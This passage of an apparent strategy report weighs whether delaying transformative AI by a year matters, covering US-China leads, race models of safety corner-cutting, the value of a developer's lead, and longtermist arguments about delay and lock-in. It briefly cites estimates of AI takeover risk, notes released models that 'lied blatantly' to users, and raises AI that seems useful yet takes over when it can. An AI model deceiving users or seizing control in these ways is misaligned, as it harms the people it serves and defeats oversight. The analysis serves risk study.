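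| Chance that the US gains a decisive strategic advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance that China does | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| How far AI has spread | Little beyond software | About a decade of use throughout the economy | Deep into the economy and society |
| Chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything | 20 to 24% | 14 to 20% | 20 to 25% |

Governments would also know more about AI if transformative AI arrived later. If it arrives in 2027, Forethought expects no binding international agreements on it and no major US government spending on AI safety. By 2035, officials would have had years to use AI and notice its dangers.

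The American chance of dominance falls by an average of nearly four percentage points a year between 2027 and 2035, but much of the fall would depend on a few events, such as China learning to make its own advanced chips. If that happened in 2031, delaying the arrival of transformative AI from 2030 to 2032 might completely change who leads, while a delay from 2027 to 2028 would have little effect.

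An extra year can lower a risk in one period and raise it in another. Forethought estimates that the danger of extreme concentration of power falls between 2027 and 2035 as institutions prepare, then rises again by 2045 as authoritarian governments gain influence. The two people who made the estimates began by expecting a later arrival to be better overall, but came to think that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. People have a better chance of answering the narrower question of which laws, tests and agreements are due within a year of the expected arrival date.

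## Does it matter which developer gets there first?

If one developer in a close race loses a year, transformative AI probably arrives a few months later than it would have, and another company builds it. How much the change of developer matters depends on how different the two companies are. One may take more care than the other or have better plans for what it builds. They may answer to different governments. One may also have a larger lead over its closest rival, which gives it time to work on safety before anyone overtakes it.

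A difference in how careful developers are can easily matter more than a delay of a few months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company is three months ahead of a less careful one, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company finishes first. If the careful company is delayed by a year, the other finishes first, three months later than the careful one would have. Without those three months of extra safety research, the less careful company's risk would be 30%. Research would have to cut the risk by 80% a year to bring it from 30% down to 20% in three months. If the less careful company's risk were 21% instead, a cut of 18% a year would be enough. So the change of order matters more than the delay unless the companies are almost equally careful or safety is improving very fast.

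The leading country is less likely to change than the leading company. The best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, so if the leading American company were delayed by a year, another American company would most likely take its place. The United States risks losing its lead mainly if all the American companies slow down together.

American officials talk as if everything depends on who gets there first. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". It points out that, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, such statements amount to assuming the largest possible advantage for the winner, which makes an agreement to pause hardest to reach.

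Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. These are good questions, but the location of the first system matters even if the government there doesn't dominate the world, because that government might be able to inspect the system or take it over, and some governments answer to courts and voters for doing so.

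### When caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how a race affects the care that developers take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score finishes first:

score = capability − safety

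The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose A has a capability of 0.9 and B has 0.6, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. B gets nothing from losing, so it will take any risk that lets it win. If B drops every precaution, it scores 0.6. A has to match that score to stay in front, so it can afford a safety level of only 0.3. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, A could afford a safety level of 0.6, because B would do at least as well by letting A finish as by winning with so few precautions. The general rule is:

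leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 1 again and A has a setback. If A loses 0.3 of its capability, the two teams are level, neither takes any precautions, and a disaster is certain. If A loses 0.6, B leads by 0.3 and the risk is 70%, as it was at the start. In this model, it makes no difference who is first, because every team has the same values and would behave the same way in the same position. Only the size of the gap matters, so a setback that leaves the two teams level is worse than a larger one that puts the other team clearly in front.

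On average, over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

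More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. When µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is 1, the average gap between them is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At a higher µ, a team gains less by cutting corners. More teams can mean less danger when each team knows only its own skill, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. In that case, if µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

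Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team has more reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and can see a rival close behind, than if it doesn't know how capable it is. This need not contradict Fudenberg and Koh's suggestion that outside evaluators could make slowing down easier, because the two models concern different kinds of information. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn that a rival has slowed and can slow down in return, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and learn only how capable everyone is. It may therefore be safer for evaluators to publish whether a company has kept its promise to slow down than how capable its unreleased models are. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites work by Stafford and colleagues, who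 found that a developer that overestimates its rival may take even more risk than if it knew the truth.

Commenters in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that teams need some safety for their AI to be useful. That is true, and it probably rules out the model's most extreme results, in which developers take no precautions. But a system could serve customers well and still be dangerous when it gets the chance to take over, so the precautions that make a product useful may not be the ones that matter most.

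Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge where they can. In an online debate, one participant argued against merging because a single good project might save everyone by finding a way to align AI and sharing it. The participant said that having two of five projects succeed may be better than having one project with a 40% chance of success. The reply was that sharing such a method would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, and that one careless project could do enough damage by itself. The opponent of merging later compromised, saying that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

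### What a lead could buy

A company with a lead has to decide when to use it. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is between one and twelve months ahead. The company would keep improving its systems until they could automate both AI research and safety research. It would then stop making them more capable and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy before handing the work over to them. It would save the rest because the AI systems would also need time to build their successors carefully.

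Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* gives advice similar to Bostrom's, which is to hurry first and pause late. It says a careful developer should advance quickly until AI makes its research more than about three times faster, and meanwhile warn people about the risks, strengthen its security and prepare to get safety research out of its models. If AI made safety work eight times faster, a developer with a three-month lead could do two years' worth of it in that time. The paper is more cautious than this calculation, because people, who wouldn't read any faster, would have to understand the research before they could rely on it.

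In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if governments cooperate and secure ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody tries to prevent one. In early 2026 he guessed that the overall chance was around 40%. He put it at perhaps 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead, and substantially lower if the lead were two or three years and Anthropic used the time well, which he thought unlikely.

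The roadmap, which is partly based on Greenblatt's ideas, describes a takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome" of its plan, even with a responsible leader. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, another alignment researcher, puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers move as fast as they can. Amodei, by contrast, thinks the right choices could make the risks very small.

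These estimates are all personal judgements, and none of them isolates the value of a lead. Greenblatt's 7% assumes cooperative governments as well as ten years, so the fall from 75% isn't due to time alone. His 20% assumes that Anthropic is the developer with the three-month lead, and someone who thinks Anthropic is no more careful than its rivals would give a different number. Dividing any of these differences by the number of months therefore doesn't give the value of a month.

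A lead of the present size doesn't seem to be enough to make the world safe. On Greenblatt's guess, even a careful company that used up a three-month lead would still face a higher risk of disaster than anyone would accept from an airline. Losing that lead would be a real loss, but the world would be in danger either way.

### Could a small lead become a large one?

Recursive self-improvement could make a lead of a few months much more important. Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months. A company three months ahead of its rival can then complete tasks about 1.7 times as long:

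ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) = 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month for both companies, the same three-month lead would make the leader's systems 2³, or 8, times as capable as its rival's. That advantage would make it easier to dominate others, which might be hard with systems only 1.7 times as capable.

The follower would still be only three months behind, so if the leader stopped, its rival would catch up in three months whether progress was fast or slow. Faster progress therefore gives the first developer more power over others without giving it more time for safety. The developer could perhaps use that power to gain time. The roadmap mentions sabotaging competitors and persuading governments to restrain them. A company able to do either would have great influence over everyone else, so its values would matter more than if its advantage were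 small.

Theft could remove the whole lead at once. Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. A cautious leader is the most exposed, since it keeps its best system unused for longest. But if China advanced mainly by stealing American work, America could slow down early and lose almost none of its lead, because China would slow down too. Distillation has a similar effect, since it also makes China's progress depend on America's.

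Research may also get harder. If the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before, the fourth takes nearly three and a half months, and a three-month lead is then less than one doubling. Between countries, a lead in research may not be enough. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that has become self-reinforcing and practically permanent. In its model, the gap between rivals may widen or narrow, depending on how advanced their AI is, how widely each has deployed it, and how much hardware and capital each has built up.

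Nobody knows yet whether the recent acceleration will last. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how many people brought their forecasts forward after METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks people have updated too much, though he says some were catching up after updating too little before. METR's staff were at Anthropic for less than three months, which is long enough to notice that progress has sped up but not to tell whether it will keep getting faster. If the doubling time fell once, from four months to two, a three-month lead would be worth a factor of 2.8. A factor of 8 would require a further acceleration.

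So far, the acceleration hasn't given Anthropic a clear lead in public models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and that Astra matched Fable on Epoch's index and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's. This fits Amodei's view that AI has begun speeding up AI research across the industry. If he is right, each company's advantage in capability over the one behind it may grow even if its lead in time does not. The companies' unreleased models could be less evenly matched.

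### Should a careful developer stay at the frontier?

If the outcome is better when a careful developer is ahead, then careful people should arguably try to build the best AI. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four types of work that could help, but acknowledges that many people worried about AI think such projects do more harm than good.

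Amodei's main argument for Anthropic is what he calls a "Race to the Top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies have to match them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, but he admits the drawback that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

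On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. He thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, so getting rivals to match them isn't worth speeding up the race to superintelligence. He likes the idea of candidates explaining their choice, but worries that some will name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the company they turned down.

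There is also some evidence that customers don't reward safety much. The participant in the merging debate who doubted that sharing would happen saw no race to the top on safety. Companies had felt pressure to publish safety policies, but the policies were weak and some developers had none. When several companies released models that lied blatantly, many customers used them anyway because they were more capable. Amodei's story about job candidates may still be true, since researchers are scarce and can be choosy.

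Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. His point applies to any careful developer at the frontier, because a company that needs investors may become less careful by the time it is first.

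Whether a careful company should compete can depend on how quickly safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 40% if any other company finishes first and 30% if the careful one does, and that the careful company has a one in four chance of winning. Competing then lowers the average risk by 2.5 percentage points. Suppose its presence also brings transformative AI forward by five months, the top of the range that one critic guessed for Anthropic in 2023. If safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, losing five months of it adds about 1.7 points, so the company should compete. At 20% a year, the loss adds about 3.5 points, so the company should stay out.

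If nobody knows how to build such systems safely, the argument for competing is much weaker. Suppose the risk is 90% if anyone else gets there first and 88% if the careful company does. The company's one in four chance of winning now lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point, while five months of research that cuts the risk by 10% a year would lower it by nearly four points. Care makes the most difference when the problem is hard enough for careless developers to fail but easy enough for careful ones to succeed.

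These sums leave out any improvement in other companies' behaviour, which Amodei emphasises. If the careful company's example lowered the risk at every other company from 40% to 38%, competing would be worth another 1.5 points. But a company doesn't have to be first to set an example. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz thinks a company could pursue it from second place or a tie for first.

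A company that has fallen behind can also help in ways other than setting an example. *Ten people on the inside* suggests that when an irresponsible company is in the lead, responsible ones should perhaps focus on safety research the leader can adopt, rather than on the risks of their own products. The roadmap considers a more drastic step, in which a responsible leader deliberately stops and lets others overtake it. The company could then put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever finishes first. Stopping would also show governments that its warnings were sincere.

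According to the roadmap, chief executives are very unlikely to choose this. It also acknowledges that rivals might not use what they were given, but warns that this is convenient for a leader to believe. Such research would have to be adoptable with little delay. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* implies that a new leader with a rival close behind can take very few precautions that slow it down if it wants to stay ahead, so it is more likely to adopt a safety method that takes a week than one that takes three months.

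## Does a one-year difference fade or last?

A company that loses its lead may feel the effects for years, but humanity could go on for millions of years after transformative AI arrives. Whether AI came in 2030 or 2031 might make no difference to people in the distant future, or they might live under a government or set of values that took hold only because it came in 2030. Philosophers who study the long-term future have worked out what would make the difference fade or last.

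### What a year costs, and what would outweigh it

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that every year people delay settling space, stars burn energy that could have supported good lives. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10 trillion. If 10 billion people could live around each star, a century's delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or 10²¹ for each year. If people could run human minds on computers, the loss would be about a million billion times greater.

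This looks like an argument for building AI as fast as possible, but Bostrom draws a different conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a year's delay costs a billionth of it. One percentage point less risk of losing the whole future is worth a hundredth of it:

1% of 1 billion years = 10 million years

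So lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years, and Bostrom thinks the justified delay is even longer. By the same arithmetic, delaying AI by one year is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year is 10 million times that threshold. But a delay that raised the risk by one in a billion would be just as clearly a mistake, so the argument favours the safer date, whether it is earlier or later.

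The loss is also a tiny share of the future by other measures. By one estimate, people who set out for distant galaxies a year late would miss about one in five billion reachable stars, because the universe is expanding. If other civilisations are spreading through space too, the loss could be as high as one in a million.

Not everyone will accept the values behind this comparison. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, names four assumptions that support this way of thinking. Roughly, they are:

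- **Period Independence:** how well history goes overall depends on how well each period goes, taken separately.
- **Additionality:** a period in which good things happen is better than an empty one.
- **Temporal Impartiality:** a period counts equally whenever it comes.
- **Risk Neutrality:** a 1% chance of something good is worth a hundredth of having it for certain.

Bostrom's ratio is most sensitive to the assumption of Temporal Impartiality. Suppose someone cares 1% less about each year than about the one before. A future of constant value is then worth only about 100 times as much as this year, however long it lasts. A year's delay loses about 1% of that value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year, not 10 million. Bostrom says his argument can accommodate some discounting, but the ratio doesn't hold even at a 1% discount rate.

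Rejecting Period Independence can strengthen the comparison. Suppose humanity could achieve nearly everything worth achieving in its first million years, after which more of the same would add little. A year's delay would then lose almost none of that value, while early extinction would still lose almost all of it. Someone who doubts that a larger population is better can still accept much of the argument because, as Beckstead notes, the loss may be in the quality of future lives rather than their number. The main exception is the view that only people alive now count, since a year is a large part of the time those people have left.

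Risk Neutrality leads to problems when probabilities are very small. Beckstead shows that the simplest theories supporting his view also imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats any chance of a finitely good one. He has no solution, though he thinks the alternatives have equally serious problems. One could reasonably ignore a one-in-a-billion change in risk and still take a change of one percentage point seriously.

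In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) claim that a much broader set of views than Bostrom's supports giving priority to the far future. That may be right, but those other views need not imply his figure of 10 million years.

### The area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a more general way to compare a change of date with other changes. He draws a curve showing how much value humanity achieves at each moment, from now until it comes to an end. The total value of the future is the area under the curve. He then describes four simple ways to change it:

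- An **advancement** moves the whole curve earlier, so that people reach every later level sooner by the same amount of time.
- A **speed-up** compresses the curve, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
- A **gain** raises the value of every future year by the same amount.
- An **enhancement** raises the value of every future year by the same percentage.

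An advancement moves all of civilisation's progress forward, here by a year, and a delay does the reverse. For example, suppose that humanity has only five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, and that a sixth year would have been worth 6.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 15 |
| A year earlier, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – | 20 |
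| A year earlier, end moves too | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – | 14 |
| A year later, same end date | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 11 |
| A year later, end moves too | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |

When progress comes a year earlier, people skip the year worth 1. If humanity's end stays on the same date, they get the year worth 6 in exchange. If the end comes a year earlier too, they get nothing in exchange. In general:

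change in value if the end date is fixed ≈ value of a year at the final level − value of a year now

change in value if the end moves too ≈ − value of a year now

The ups and downs in between don't affect the result. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* compares the case where the end also comes earlier to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

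Faster progress wouldn't change when humanity ends if the cause is external, such as the sun burning out or an asteroid impact, but it would bring the end forward if people cause it themselves, for example by inventing a weapon that nobody could control. Ord doesn't say which is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He concludes that the usual case for advancing all progress is incomplete because it depends on what eventually ends humanity, which people who make that case rarely discuss.

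He also suggests that if the final years are 10 times as good as the present ones, a year's advancement is worth it on average as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. The loss is always 1 unit, and a 10% chance of gaining 10 units offsets it.

Suppose that humanity has a million years left, and that the value of life soon rises from 1 unit a year to 10 and stays there. The future is then worth about 10 million units. Moving all progress forward by a year adds 9 units if the end date is fixed, and loses 1 if the end also comes a year sooner. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point adds 100,000. Ord similarly finds that, for a future of this length, a year's advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve, since getting all of civilisation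 a year ahead might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

Advancing progress by a year might also avoid some danger. Suppose that civilisation at its present stage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying itself each year, perhaps through nuclear war, and that moving everything forward means spending one year less at this stage. Avoiding that danger is worth about 1,000 units, far more than the 9 from the better final year. But this benefit applies only to state risks, which build up with the time spent at a stage. Moving all progress forward brings a step risk, which comes from a transition itself, closer without making it smaller.

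### Moving AI alone

Delaying only AI leaves everything else on schedule until the date AI would have arrived. If AI would have driven most progress in science, medicine and space travel from then on, delaying it by a year also delays nearly all of that progress by a year.

The delay therefore moves most of the later curve back by a year and gives people another year to prepare for the transition. In the million-year example, the shift loses 9 units if the end date is fixed. The extra preparation makes up for this loss if it lowers existential risk by 0.00009 percentage points, or a little under one in a million. For the year to reduce risk by so little, people would have to waste almost all of it, or it would have to create new dangers that nearly cancelled out its benefits.

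Suppose advancing all progress would be bad, but advancing some parts of it, such as better institutions, would be good. Ord argues that advancing only the remaining parts would then probably be even worse than advancing everything. He thinks this could be a reason to delay some technological and economic progress. The argument doesn't show that AI is one of the parts to delay, but a developer can't defend an earlier date just by pointing out that progress has usually been good for people.

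### If life reaches a plateau

Paul Christiano, among others, has argued that faster progress does little for the distant future because progress can't continue forever. Even if growth slowed to a hundredth of today's rate, every atom in the galaxy would have to be worth far more than all of modern society long before the sun burned out, which is absurd. So at some point life will be about as good as technology can make it. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, people in the 19th century would have been much better off. But much the same things would then have happened 100 years sooner, and people in the distant future would hardly notice the difference.

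Suppose life improves steadily from 1 unit a year to 10 over the next 90 years and then stops improving. If all progress comes a year earlier, each of those 90 years is a tenth of a unit better, which adds up to 9 units. After that, every year is worth 10 units either way, so the yearly gain disappears, but the 9 units still count towards the total. If humanity's end also comes a year earlier, people lose a final year worth 10 units, and the total is 1 unit lower than if progress had not sped up.

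Ord therefore thinks the date can still matter if there is a plateau. If the plateau is a civilisation spread over billions of worlds, reaching it a year sooner could be worth an enormous amount, which is Bostrom's point about the wasted stars. But this amount is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, while the value of avoiding extinction is a thousand times greater in the longer future. Ord and Christiano thus agree that avoiding extinction matters more, and differ mainly over whether to call the value of arriving a year sooner negligible.

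Another reply to Christiano is that some dangers come at times that don't depend on human progress. If progress were a year ahead, people might be ready for an asteroid that would otherwise have killed them. Ord finds this intriguing but notes that natural dangers are small. The fossil record suggests they have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a century. Being ready a year sooner is then worth at most about 100 units in the million-year example, and progress also seems to create larger dangers than the natural ones it removes.

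The plateau argument is weakest if value never stops growing. If the value of each year grew by 2% a year until a fixed end, having everything happen a year earlier would make every future year 2% better, which would be worth as much as cutting existential risk from 20% to 18.4%. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for very long. If people spread through space, their resources would grow roughly with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run.

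### When a small difference can last

Most improvements would have happened eventually even without the people who first made them. Ord notes that farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought its benefits forward without adding any that humanity would never otherwise have had. Because of this replaceability, a change that looks like a permanent gain or enhancement is often only an advancement.

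The main exception is lock-in, where an early arrangement or set of values becomes so hard to change that there may be no later opportunity to improve it. In Ord's example, humanity's guiding values become fixed at some point, so any improvement made before then could last for millions of years. Forethought lists mechanisms for locking in values and concentrating power among the main challenges of an explosion in AI progress.

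History gives reason to doubt that anyone could lock in anything for so long. Every past empire has ended, and rulers have often failed to control even their successors. Rulers die and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, but AI might remove both obstacles if a ruler could rely on machines that never age, never change their goals and obey every command. Nobody knows whether such a system would last a century, let alone a million years, but even a small chance of permanent effects matters.

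If lock-in came with transformative AI, delaying the AI by a year would also give the world's values another year to change before they became fixed. Suppose values are slowly improving, so that each extra year makes the locked-in future 0.01% better. In the million-year example, a one-year delay then gains 1,000 units, over 100 times the loss from moving the curve back. If values are getting worse at the same rate, the delay loses 1,000 units. Anyone arguing for delay on these grounds therefore needs some evidence that values will improve over the coming year, and people with different politics will disagree about whether they will.

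Small differences can also last without anyone trying to make them permanent. An advanced civilisation may have several stable ways to run itself, each hard to leave, and a small early difference could decide which one it settles into. A year matters in this way only if the world happens to be close to a dividing line between them when transformative AI arrives. For example, if two rival governments are nearly level, a year could change which of them gets transformative AI first, and that could decide which sets the terms.

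### The same path or a different one

Beckstead distinguishes trajectory changes, which alter where humanity is heading, from speeding up development along the same path. His main thesis is that what matters most is the general path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. *Past and future trajectory changes* uses "trajectory change" more narrowly, for lasting improvements other than preventing existential catastrophes, and requires them to be "sticky".

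Inventing the light bulb a year earlier made a difference that faded, because someone else would have invented it before long. Writing the US Constitution had a more lasting effect, because a different group of men could easily have written a different document, and Americans have found theirs hard to change.

A one-year delay to transformative AI could do either, or both. With the million-year future and invented sizes for each effect, the results are:

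| What the year's delay does | Change in value (units) |
|---|---|
| Moves later progress back, with a fixed end date | −9 |
| Moves later progress back, and the end with it | +1 |
| Adds a year of other dangers, at 1 in 10,000 a year | −1,000 |
| Improves the values people lock in by 0.01% | +1,000 |
| Makes the better of two lasting outcomes 0.1 percentage points more likely, if they are worth 10 and 6 units a year | +4,000 |
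| Lowers existential risk by 0.1 percentage points | +10,000 |

Even a small change to the path is worth hundreds of times as much as the shift in the date, but that ratio depends on how long humanity lasts. If humanity had only a thousand years left, lowering existential risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about 10 units, barely more than the 9 lost by moving the curve back. So someone who expects humanity to end fairly soon regardless has much more reason to care about the date for its own sake.

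It is harder to say how much the paths themselves differ. If nearly all surviving civilisations eventually use their opportunities well, a one-year difference affects the distant future mainly by changing existential risk. If survivors can settle permanently into futures ranging from mediocre to wonderful, the laws, values and balance of power at the time of transition matter too. These two cases are not fully separate, because many philosophers would count a rigid world government that forbade all further improvement as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

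A year's delay would also change many other things, including which people meet and which children are born, and some of those changes could affect the whole future. A child born because AI came late might become a great peacemaker or a tyrant, and nobody choosing the date could know which. Ord points out that such chaotic effects don't help us judge whether an earlier or later date is better, because only a systematic change in the expected outcome counts for or against a date.
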